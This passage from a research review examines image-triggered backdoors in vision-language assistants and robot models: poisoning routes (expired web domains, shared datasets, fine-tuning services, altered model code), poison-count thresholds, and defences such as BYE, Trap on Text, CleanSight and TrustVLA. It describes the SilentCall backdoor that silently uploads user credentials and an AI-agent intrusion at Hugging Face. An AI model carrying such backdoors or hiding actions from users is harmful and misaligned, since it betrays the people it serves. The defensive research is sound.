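They also tested a physical Franka arm on three tabletop tasks. The unpoisoned model's task success rate was only 29.3%. The backdoored model's was 28.3% without the trigger and about 5% with it, a drop of about 23 percentage points. The reported attack success rate of 79.8% is relative to that low baseline.

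Zhou and colleagues chose the stable parts using tuning runs that included the LIBERO suites and robot recordings, the same kinds of data they later used to test the attack. A real attacker would not have the victim's data, but the parts differed so much in stability that other data would probably have led to the same choice, at least for owners who tune in the usual way. An owner who trained the language backbone much harder than usual would change the parts that INFUSE relies on, and the experiments don't cover that case.

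### The missing test of safety fine-tuning

The experiments on image triggers all use clean data for ordinary tasks in the later training. A brief search of preprints found no tests of safety fine-tuning, with refusal data or preference training, on an assistant with an image-triggered backdoor. Such a test may exist, but for now the text-only results are the best guide.

Mixing refusal examples in with the poison doesn't prevent a backdoor from forming, as *BackdoorVLM* showed with a complete image as the trigger. Later refusal training is a different test because the poisoned examples are no longer present to reinforce the link between the trigger and the payload.

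Safety fine-tuning of vision assistants has its own weaknesses. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested a version of LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests from VLGuard, a public safety dataset. The model refused nearly all of these requests as written, but complied with 29% of them when the researchers reworded each one once to begin with a different question word. When they tried three or more rewordings, at least one succeeded for more than half of the requests, and the rate approached 90% with further attempts.

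The cause was a pattern in the training data, where one question word opened more than 80% of the harmless questions and another opened only harmful ones. The model had learned to rely partly on the opening word when deciding whether to refuse, so it also refused harmless questions that began with the word linked to harmful ones. Chen and colleagues compare the word that gets harmful requests answered to a backdoor trigger, although nobody planted it.

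They did not test a model with a planted backdoor, and their finding leaves open whether refusal training would remove one. If refusal training teaches a model to react to the wording of the question, it may not affect a trigger in the image. But the question is the same with or without the trigger, so a refusal learned from the wording might carry over to triggered inputs, much as realignment carried over to requests with short text triggers. In that case, safety fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor triggered by a small patch, while one triggered by a complete image might last longer.

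Testing whether later training removes the backdoor would not take much computing power. A researcher could plant a harmful-answer backdoor in an open assistant, tune a second copy on the same data without the poison, and then give both copies the same refusal and preference training. The second copy is essential because safety training should reduce harmful answers in both, so only the difference between them on triggered images measures what remains of the backdoor.

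## How poisoned data and models reach an assistant

Later training may not remove a backdoor, so it is important to keep poisoned material out of the model from the start. Most attack papers assume that the poison is already in the training set or that the attacker runs the training. A real attacker needs a way in, such as a web page, a shared dataset, a fine-tuning service or a model download, and each route limits what the attacker can plant.

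### Images behind expired web addresses

Most large image-text datasets are lists that pair captions with the web addresses of images, and anyone training on one has to download the images. The captions are fixed once the maintainers publish the list, but whoever owns an address can change the image there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can take over such addresses by buying expired domain names.

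"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a 2022 check of every domain in ten datasets and the price of buying the lapsed ones. The table lists four of the datasets, with the number of images calculated from the percentages.

| Dataset | Images on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | Approximate number of images | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
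| Conceptual Captions (3.3 million pairs) | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 | at least 29 |
| Conceptual 12M (12 million) | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 | not given |
| LAION-400M (408 million) | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M (747 million) | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 | at least 5 |

An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it and some domains had lapsed in the meantime.

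To find out whether anybody still downloads the images on these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They returned an error for every image, so they poisoned nothing. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Developers who use a copy saved earlier are not exposed to this attack.

The attacker can't change the captions, which rules out payloads that have to be in the caption, such as ImgTrojan's jailbreak text. A Shadowcast-style attack fits better, because the attacker can find captions that already describe the destination concept and replace the images paired with them with altered ones. Choosing images by caption costs more than the $60 that buys the cheapest images regardless of caption.

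Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack of this kind on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images that had suitable captions, on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total, and trained a CLIP-style model on the data. The model put a chosen image in the attacker's category 60% of the time, with only 0.00025% of the data poisoned. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen harmless picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

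Poisoning an encoder's training data looks like a weaker route into an assistant, because Liu and Zhang had little success with it. Poison could also enter when a developer trains the projector. LLaVA trains its projector on 595,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. An attacker who controlled 0.08% of those pairs would have about 480 images, and if one caption in a hundred mentioned the chosen subject, only about five would be useful.

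A maintainer can close this route by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets and report that six followed their recommendation. They also added hash checking to the most popular download tool. But three datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes, and nearly all the third-party tools for two older face datasets did not check their hashes. These observations go up to 2023.

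Hash checks may have been slow to catch on because they also reject harmless changes, and websites routinely resize and recompress their images. By August 2022, nine months after the original collection, about 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed measurably. A developer who rejected every changed file would have lost about 45% of the dataset, nearly all of it for harmless reasons.

Text from the web has a similar weakness. Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a known schedule, and its software copies the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues point out that someone could edit an article minutes before it is copied. Volunteers would soon undo the edit, but the snapshot would keep it. Poisoned text matters for image triggers too, because an attacker who has planted a backdoor triggered by typed text in the language backbone may be able to activate it with an image.

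### A fixed number of examples or a fixed share

Researchers have to vary the size of the dataset to separate the effect of the number of poisoned samples from that of their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this with text models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

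The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a drop of about twentyfold that did not weaken the attack. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. However, they increased only the harmless instructions in the clean data. They always used equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals, which compete most directly with the backdoor.

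In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a more complicated payload in a 4-billion-parameter text model that runs commands for its user. Once the system date reaches 2026, the model does the requested work but adds a command that uploads the user's credentials, and doesn't mention it in its reply. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs and counted a backdoor as planted if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

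No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when the poison was nearly half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, success depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

Too much poisoned data also makes a backdoor easy to notice, because the backdoor fires more often on requests without the trigger. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When the poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 did.

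Neither study tested images, and a toy calculation suggests why their result may not carry over. Suppose each poisoned example raises the model's tendency to give the payload by $a$, each clean example lowers it by $c$, and the backdoor works once the total reaches $S$. With $B$ clean examples, the attacker needs

$$N = \frac{S + cB}{a}$$

poisoned ones. If clean examples have no effect on the backdoor, then $c = 0$ and the count alone matters. With $S = 5$ and $a = 0.02$, the attacker needs 250 examples however large the dataset is. If $c$ is as small as 0.0001, the attacker needs 350 examples beside 20,000 clean ones but 5,250 beside a million. In very large datasets the requirement approaches a fixed share, $c/a$, which is 0.5% here.

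A rare phrase looks like nothing else in the training text, so $c$ should be close to zero. A small patch barely changes a frozen encoder's features, so each clean image probably weakens the backdoor a little. If so, an optimised trigger or a whole image would follow the count rule more closely than a plain patch would. An experiment could easily test this guess by planting the same image backdoor with 100 to 2,000 poisoned examples in clean sets of, say, 10,000 and 500,000.

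None of the experiments on vision-language assistants covered here did that. The closest result is the test with 1,000 images in LAION-400M, but it used a CLIP model and only one dataset size. The earlier comparison of BackdoorVLM with MABA also weakly suggests that the count matters more.

Shadowcast and VL-Trojan needed far fewer than 750 poisoned examples, so that number is not a minimum for every attack. SilentCall's model had to learn to write an exact command alongside its normal work, which is harder than learning to output "banana". These thresholds matter mainly to an attacker who can only add data, because an attacker who supplies the model can use any amount of poisoned data and release the training run that worked.

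### Shared instruction sets and users' own data

An instruction-tuning set includes the answers the model learns to give, so an attacker who publishes one, as CBV's attacker does, controls both the images and the payload.

Developers rarely train on a single dataset. If a dataset with 5% poisoned samples makes up a tenth of the training mixture, the overall poison rate drops to 0.5%, and CBV was already much weaker at 2%. But if an attack depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share, mixing gives no protection.

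Hashes let a developer check that a dataset hasn't changed since a colleague reviewed it, but a set that its publisher poisoned from the start will match its own hashes. If a new set reuses COCO photographs, the developer can instead compare them with the official COCO files, which would reveal CBV's altered images. This check would not work for photographs that the attacker supplied.

Poisoned data can also come from the people who write fine-tuning examples. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy these examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, and that researchers have studied the feasibility of such attacks much less than the feasibility of web poisoning.

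An attacker may need only a user account to poison a small fine-tune, because an app that trains on its users' screenshots or photographs accepts whatever they upload, as in the VIBMA attack on phone agents. VIBMA needs a large share of the training data to be poisoned, so this route is realistic only for apps with few contributors.

A limit on examples per account would make poisoning harder. With a limit of ten, an attacker would need 20 accounts that look unrelated to place 200 examples. Developers who record which account supplied each example can also remove one account's contributions later and retrain.

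### Fine-tuning services

Some model providers customise a model on examples that customers upload. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues consider what happens when the uploaded images contain a visual trigger. They give the example of a medical company that tunes a model on its radiology images and reports. If someone has tampered with those files, the provider unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model.

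The customer could also be the attacker, who tunes a well-known company's model and offers it to the public as an assistant. Users may trust the assistant because of the company that made the model. This attacker doesn't have the weights and can't change the training method, so they are closer to a data-only attacker than to a model supplier, except that they can choose the whole dataset.

Researchers have tested data poisoning on commercial services. Souly and colleagues repeated some of their fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public interface, using text triggers. With BEAT, Zhan and colleagues used OpenAI's service to plant a backdoor with a visual trigger in GPT-4o, after a first attempt failed.

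Unlike someone who downloads a finished model, the provider sees every example and can refuse a dataset. Searching for harmful answers would catch some of the data that Souly and colleagues used, but it would be less useful against the household agent's poisoned examples, which show the agent picking up a knife and putting it on a sofa. Rong and colleagues propose that the provider look for backdoors while the tuned model is in use.

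### Downloaded models, adapters and the code that comes with them

An attacker who publishes a model has the most control. SilentCall's larger, 8-billion-parameter version averaged within about half a percentage point of the original model's score across 18 benchmarks, and it sent the credentials on at least 99.7% of triggered requests. A developer choosing a model by its scores would have no reason to reject it. Tampered vision encoders and projectors can pass the same kind of test while containing an image-triggered backdoor.

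Attackers can also publish a LoRA adapter, which users merge into a model they already trust. Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security treats this as a separate kind of access because the attacker never touches the victim's training. ImgTrojan trained only an adapter and the projector, so those two small files could have carried its backdoor. A suspicious user can easily detach an adapter, but usually has no official version to compare it with. Some older attacks that edit a model's weights directly may be less of a concern, because they lost much of their effect when Li and colleagues tested them on recent open text models.

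A model download can include program code as well as weights. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, hid a backdoor in that code. Their altered file adds one step to the model's calculation. If $\phi$ is the model's internal representation at some layer, the file replaces it with

$$\tilde\phi = \phi + s\,T(x)$$

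where $T(x)$ is 1 if the user's text contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The vector $s$ pushes the representation towards the payload. To find it, the attacker averages the representation over a few dozen examples of the wanted behaviour and subtracts the average over ordinary examples. The attacker doesn't have to train the model or poison any data.

The added step changes the model's answers only when the trigger is present, so benchmarks without the trigger cannot reveal it. With the trigger, LLaVA-1.5 refused to answer 98.7% and 99.8% of the questions in two test sets, and Qwen3-VL refused all of them. Other versions of the attack made the models call harmful pictures harmless or name the wrong make of car.

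The trigger in the refusal tests was the word "image", which ordinary users type so often that they would discover a deployed version on the first day. A rare character would not be discovered so quickly. Because the trigger is always text, these results are evidence about the delivery route, not about image triggers. The same kind of code could examine pixels instead, but Briglia and colleagues did not build that.

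They argue that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the trigger detector intact because the detector has no trainable weights. This is correct, but fine-tuning can change the later layers that respond to $s$, so the payload might weaken even though the code still detects the trigger.

The backdoor works only if the victim runs the supplier's code. In a widely used software library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, users must explicitly allow this. This permission request is a poor warning sign, because legitimate models from Microsoft and Salesforce need it too. A supplier can also distribute the code as an ordinary software package, such as one advertised as a way to run a popular model faster.

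Briglia and colleagues tested whether people would spot the added code by giving 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and backdoored versions of the files for two models. When asked which version they preferred, 8 chose the backdoored file for Qwen3-VL and 10 chose it for BLIP, and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning that a backdoor might be present, one person found it in the Qwen3-VL file and nobody found it in the BLIP file.

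The study had 14 participants, too few for a reliable detection rate. The reviewers had only five minutes after the warning, but they were looking at the right files, which is easier than searching a whole repository.

For a common design such as LLaVA, developers can load the downloaded weights into the official code and discard the supplier's code, though the study did not test this. Doing so removes the added step and leaves the vector $s$ unused among the weights. It does not protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

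### Two break-ins in 2026

Attackers have already used the software channel, though not to plant backdoors in models. LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a single way to call many different language models. On March 24, 2026, somebody uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them.

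Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) describes malware that collected passwords and keys, spread across clusters of servers and installed backdoors in the ordinary security sense of hidden access to a computer. According to the article, the package is usually downloaded more than 95 million times a month. At an even rate that would be nearly 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes, although many users would have requested an older version.

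LiteLLM's developers suspect the attack began in a security scanner they used when building releases, according to the notice quoted in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026). Customers who ran the official container image were safe because that image names the exact version of every package it needs. These accounts describe stolen credentials but no altered model or dataset files.

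The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer to the models themselves. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through a malicious dataset. The dataset contained hidden code, not poisoned training examples, and two flaws in the company's processing software caused that code to run. The intruder, a group of AI agents, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) connects the incident to one of its own model evaluations.

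Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that users host on the site), and verified that its published software was clean. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later finding that the intruder read no customer content except five datasets, which seem connected to cybersecurity benchmarks, judging by their names.

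Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that these findings have limits. For example, the absence of an unauthorised release doesn't prove that the intruder lacked the access to make one.

An intruder who could overwrite a popular vision encoder on a model-hosting site would reach every developer who downloaded it afterwards, without persuading anyone to trust a new supplier. Comparing the file with the official release would not reveal the change if the official release were itself the altered file. Developers would notice the change if they checked the file against a hash recorded from an earlier download, but not if they always requested the newest version.

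None of the incident reports or attack papers cited here describes an image-triggered backdoor found in a deployed or publicly shared assistant. The closest case is the accidental backdoor that Huang and colleagues found in Conceptual Captions and in an open CLIP-type model trained on it.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had used expired domains to poison Conceptual Captions or LAION-400M. They found one domain in Conceptual Captions that had changed owners and now returned different images, which were advertisements. Their search could detect only images swapped after the datasets were released, so it would have missed any poisoned image that was already online when the maintainers collected their lists of image URLs.

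## Finding and removing a visual backdoor

A developer can look for a visual backdoor in the training data before fine-tuning, or check each request while the assistant is in use. Most of the defences below examine the model's attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. The language backbone has a few dozen layers, and each layer has several heads that compute separate sets of these weights. When a trigger activates a backdoor, much of the attention tends to move to the trigger, or from the question to the image, which a developer can measure.

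### Screening examples before training

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, start by fine-tuning the model on the whole suspect dataset, which plants any backdoor the data contains. Their method, Believe Your Eyes (BYE), then runs every training example through this model. It records how the attention behind the first word of the answer spreads over the image tokens, of which LLaVA-1.5 has 576. If $a_t$ is the share that falls on token $t$, the entropy

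$$H = -\sum_t a_t \log a_t$$

is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated. Attention spread evenly over 576 tokens has an entropy of 6.4. If 90% of it falls on one token and the rest is even, the entropy is about 1.0.

Attention covers the things the question is about in a clean photograph, but collapses onto the patch in a poisoned one. A poisoned dataset therefore produces two clusters of attention entropy values in some layers. BYE fits two bell curves to each layer's values and keeps the layers where the curves are well separated. It averages each example's entropy over those layers and discards the low-entropy cluster. The developer then fine-tunes again on the remaining examples. The method needs no clean reference data, but it requires two fine-tuning runs and a pass through the dataset.

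Rong and colleagues tested BYE on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, with 10% of the training examples poisoned. The trigger was a small black square in the centre of the image, and the payload was a fixed sentence. The datasets covered science questions (ScienceQA), abstract diagrams (IconQA), everyday captions (Flickr30k) and satellite images (RSVQA). The fourth column below is calculated from the detection rates.

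| Model and dataset | Poisoned examples detected | Share of flagged examples that were poisoned | Poisoned examples left | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 94.7% | 98.8% | 33 of 622 | 97.3% | 0.05% |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 86.4% | 99.9% | 136 of 1,000 | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 80.3% | 95.8% | 197 of 1,000 | 82.8% | 1.4% |
| LLaVA, RSVQA | 99.4% | 99.8% | 6 of 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.0% |
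| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.9% | 92.4% | 13 of 622 | 97.1% | 9.0% |
| InternVL, IconQA | 91.0% | 98.9% | 90 of 1,000 | 92.1% | 6.9% |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 82.0% | 95.7% | 180 of 1,000 | 76.6% | 12.4% |
| InternVL, RSVQA | 99.8% | 99.1% | 2 of 1,000 | 99.8% | 7.2% |

Dropping 20% of the data at random left every attack success rate above 76%. The cleaned models scored within about three points of the poisoned ones on clean test data.

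With the default trigger, BYE discarded only about seven of 5,600 good examples for LLaVA on ScienceQA. With a checkerboard patch, or with several patches scattered over the image, it discarded about 150, or 2.6%. The attack success rate after cleaning was still only 0.04% for the checkerboard and 1.2% for the scattered patches.

All these tests used a 10% poison rate, which is enough for the poisoned examples to form their own cluster. At 1%, they might blend into the lower tail of the clean examples. Attention could also be concentrated in a clean example if the question is about one small detail, such as the number on a bus. But BYE catches poison that a caption-similarity filter would miss, because it doesn't depend on whether the text fits the picture.

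### Checking requests at a fine-tuning service

A provider that customises models for its customers can also monitor the finished model for active triggers. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity*, Rong and colleagues report that when a visual trigger is active, the model barely reacts to changes in the question, and its confidence in its answer stays unusually stable across those changes. They attribute both signs to the triggered image taking a larger share of the model's attention, which leaves the question with less influence.

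Their filter, Trap on Text, answers each request twice. The second time, it keeps the image but replaces every token of the question with a random one. It then makes two comparisons:

- **Shared text.** If the two answers have a phrase of some minimum length in common, the request is suspicious.
- **Confidence.** The filter averages the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities over each answer. If the two averages are nearly equal, a suspicious request counts as triggered.

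Suppose a driver asks whether the light is green. A clean model might answer "no" with an entropy of 0.2, then give a rambling answer with an entropy of 2.5 when the question is replaced with gibberish. A triggered model might write the same refusal both times, with entropies of 0.05 and 0.06. The filter would block only the triggered model's answer.

Rong and colleagues used the same two models on ScienceQA and IconQA. They poisoned 10% of the data so that a trigger made the model refuse to answer. The trigger was either a small patch or a picture blended over the whole image. The filter cut the ASR from between 91% and 100% to at most 0.3%, and accuracy on clean questions changed by no more than 0.01 points. When only 1% of the ScienceQA data was poisoned, the ASR with the filter was 4.8% for the patch and 1.7% for the blended picture.

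These datasets may have made detection easy. In the BYE tests, the correct answer to every ScienceQA and IconQA question is a single letter. If that was also true here, a longer phrase shared by two answers would almost certainly be the payload. Captioning would be harder, because a clean model may describe a photograph in similar words whether or not the question makes sense. Only the confidence comparison would then prevent a false alarm, and the paper does not test captioning.

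Trap on Text doesn't need the model's weights, but it does need the model's probabilities for each word, which a provider has and an ordinary customer may not. It also needs a second answer to every request, so it could roughly double the computation. The paper gives no running times.

### Masking the trigger during use: CleanSight

Blocking a triggered request leaves the user without an answer. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to recover the correct answer instead. They found that blurring a triggered image barely weakens a backdoor in LLaVA, but forcing the model to spread its attention evenly over the image removes the backdoor, even when the trigger's pixels are unchanged.

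Their defence, CleanSight, looks at the layers where the backbone begins to combine image and text, the tenth to the twelfth in LLaVA-1.5. For each head it computes

$$S = \frac{\text{attention on the image tokens}}{\text{attention on the question tokens}}$$

CleanSight computes 96 ratios for each request, one for each of the 32 heads in each of three layers. It standardizes each ratio using the mean and standard deviation for clean requests, then takes the length of the resulting vector. If the length exceeds the 99th percentile for 200 clean examples, CleanSight flags the request. In every later layer, it then hides the image tokens that received unusually high attention from any head. The model can still answer the question, probably because it has already combined the ordinary parts of the image with the text.

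Zhang and colleagues planted six kinds of backdoor in LLaVA-1.5 by training its projector on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned. Without a defence, the attack success rate was between 92% and 100% on four datasets. CleanSight reduced it to at most 4.7%, while blurring left it at 85% or more. Most of these rates are multiples of 1/256, so a reported rate of 0% probably means no successes in 256 tries, and the true rate could be as high as 1.4%.

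They write that performance on clean inputs stays almost identical, and in most of their tests it does. However, for the model with VLOOD's backdoor, accuracy on the OK-VQA questions fell from 66.5 to 53.3, and the Flickr8k caption score fell from 104 to 86. If both OK-VQA scores come from the same questions, at least 13% of the clean answers must have changed, far more than the 1% the threshold is meant to allow. On another dataset, with simpler attacks, the false alarm rate was between 1% and 7%.

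CleanSight should add little computation because it doesn't retrain anything or generate a second answer, but Zhang and colleagues report no running times. The operator needs access to the model's attention weights and a few clean examples. With only about ten examples, the false alarm rate rose to nearly 20%.

The supplement to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* reports that CleanSight cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 0% for all three triggers tested on Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. It also describes attackers who know the defence and train the backdoor to keep the model's attention looking normal. These backdoors were sometimes weaker even without CleanSight, and their ASR with it was at most 7.4%.

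CleanSight assumes that the attacker changed only the projector or a LoRA adapter, and neither document tests a tampered encoder. BadVision's encoder gives a triggered image the features of an ordinary photograph, so CleanSight might find no unusual tokens to hide.

### Painting over the trigger: TrustVLA

A robot that stops whenever its model looks suspicious is safe but not useful. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore try to remove the trigger from the camera image before the model chooses a movement. They assume the user has a finished model, access to its internal state and some recordings of normal operation.

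The detector measures how much evidence for any word the model has gathered at each image token. It feeds the token's internal vector into the layer that normally picks the next word. If $E$ is the sum of the exponentials of the resulting scores and $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary, the uncertainty at that token is

$$U = \frac{V}{E + 2V}$$

In a normal scene, $U$ varies from place to place. For example, two tokens with $E = V$ and $E = 4V$ have uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.17. If a trigger multiplies the evidence everywhere by ten, these fall to 0.08 and 0.02, and most of the difference disappears. TrustVLA combines this flattening with two related measures in one score and flags any image that scores above a threshold set on clean recordings.

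To find the cause, TrustVLA then uses attention to pick out a few small regions, each at most 16 of the 256 image tokens. It masks each one and checks whether the score returns to normal. If masking a region works, TrustVLA fills that region in from its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the model. If none works, it is meant to halt the robot.

Fu and colleagues tested OpenVLA with two backdoors, BadVLA and INFUSE, which was built to survive an owner's later training. For each backdoor, they did 500 runs with the trigger and 500 without on each of the four LIBERO suites. With the trigger and no defence, the arm completed no tasks. With the TrustVLA defence, it completed between 84% and 98% of them, depending on the suite and the attack. TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs for BadVLA and all 2,000 for INFUSE, with no false alarms in 4,000 clean runs. It lowered success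 without the trigger by at most 1.2 percentage points.

The remaining failures came mostly from the repair. With BadVLA, painting over the trigger at its known location gave an average success rate of 96%, compared with 90% when TrustVLA located the trigger itself. Cluttered scenes were the hardest.

Each decision by the model took a little over 100 milliseconds, and monitoring added 6 to 21 milliseconds. In triggered runs, the search for a trigger ran in 3% to 8% of decisions. If the searches account for all the extra time in those runs, each took roughly 0.35 to 0.4 seconds, a noticeable pause for a moving arm.

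Repairing the weights did much worse. Resetting the 20% of modules that had changed most from the official version did almost nothing against BadVLA and left INFUSE with 60% of its effect. Pruning suspicious units destroyed the arm's ability to do ordinary tasks. Both methods change the model for every input, as does removing a low-rank part of the projector, which worked well for only two of four payloads in *ProjLens*.

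### Large triggers, real objects and poison without a trigger

"Not tested" below means that the papers on these four defences report no such test. Other researchers may have run one.

| Hard case | BYE | Trap on Text | CleanSight | TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large or diffuse trigger | Several patches at once: ASR 1.2%. Whole-image triggers not tested | Blended picture: ASR 0% | Blended picture, warping and a faint pattern: ASR 0% to 2.7% | Whole-image triggers outside what it can repair |
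| Natural object | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Purple block beside a real arm: partial recovery |
| Payload that depends on the context | Not tested | Only reworded refusals: ASR 3.8% to 4.5% | Fixed phrase inside an otherwise normal answer: ASR 0% to 4.7% | Not tested |
| Poisoning without a trigger | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

BYE looks for attention concentrated in a small area, so a trigger that covers the whole picture could defeat it. CleanSight compares the image as a whole with the question, which probably explains its good results on diffuse triggers.

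Natural objects are a different problem because a clean model also has reason to look at something like a red balloon beside a road or a knife on a worktop. In the only test with a real object, a robot arm with BadVLA's backdoor had to move strawberries into a bowl or stack blocks. With no trigger in view, it succeeded in 17 of 30 attempts with the strawberries and 28 of 30 with the blocks. A purple block on the table cut these to one success each, and TrustVLA restored them to 15 and 24. The purple block is easy to paint over because the task doesn't need it, but FlowHijack's upside-down cup may be the object the arm is supposed to pick up, and painting over it would ruin the task.

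TrojVLM and VLOOD come closest to a payload that varies with the picture, but they still insert the same phrase every time. Phantasia's answers are harder to catch because they fit the picture, but Trap on Text might catch them, since the hidden question never changes. Trap on Text should do worse against BadSem, because scrambling the question also removes the mismatch that triggers the backdoor.

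The assumption behind all four methods fails for Shadowcast. The user's photograph is unaltered, so there is no region to mask and no abnormal input to block. The poisoned training images also have no patch to concentrate attention. A developer would do better to search the dataset for many captions that make the same claim, as *TraceGuard* does, or to compare the model's answers about sensitive subjects before and after fine-tuning.

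### Are five poisoned examples few enough?

Suppose a developer screens 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, with a filter that flags 95% of the poisoned examples and 2% of the clean ones. This removes 95 poisoned examples and 198 clean ones, leaving five poisoned examples among 9,707, or about 0.05%.

Losing 198 good examples hardly matters. An inspector could also check all 293 flagged examples in about 49 minutes, at ten seconds each. They would recognise a planted sentence but would probably approve a clean-label image.

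For an ordinary image trigger with a fixed payload, five poisoned examples are probably few enough. Zhang and colleagues' supplement reports the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5, before any defence, for different numbers of poisoned examples in a training set of 3,000.

| Poisoned examples (calculated from the rate) | Small patch | Blended picture | Faint pattern, different for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
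| 300 | 98.8% | 92.6% | 37.1% |
| 30 | 100% | 87.5% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three poisoned examples planted no backdoor, while 30 planted a working one. This dataset contains five and is three times as large.

A filter that catches 95% of 100 poisoned examples leaves about five. That may be enough if the trigger is a memorised photograph, since ImgTrojan's attack seemed to work with a single poisoned image, though the evidence is thin. If the filter's misses are independent, at least one of the 100 examples gets through 99.4% of the time. The filter would need a detection rate of 99.3% to have even a 50% chance of catching them all.

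The number of poisoned examples left after screening is also a poor guide to the final ASR. In the BYE tests, LLaVA had an ASR of 1.4% after screening left 197 poisoned Flickr30k examples, whereas InternVL had an ASR of 7.2% after screening left two poisoned RSVQA examples. The examples BYE misses may be those in which the trigger attracted little attention, and these may also teach the backdoor less. InternVL's ASR stayed between 7% and 12% whether two or 180 examples were left, so the remaining examples probably aren't the main cause of its ASR. Part of the backdoor could have carried over from the first fine-tuning run if the second run started from the weights the first produced.

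If a second filter also caught 95% and its misses were unrelated to the first one's, an average of 0.25 poisoned examples would remain instead of five. BYE and CleanSight both detect unusual attention to the image, so a trigger that gets past one is more likely than average to get past the other. Searching the captions for repeated passages would complement BYE better because it doesn't depend on attention.
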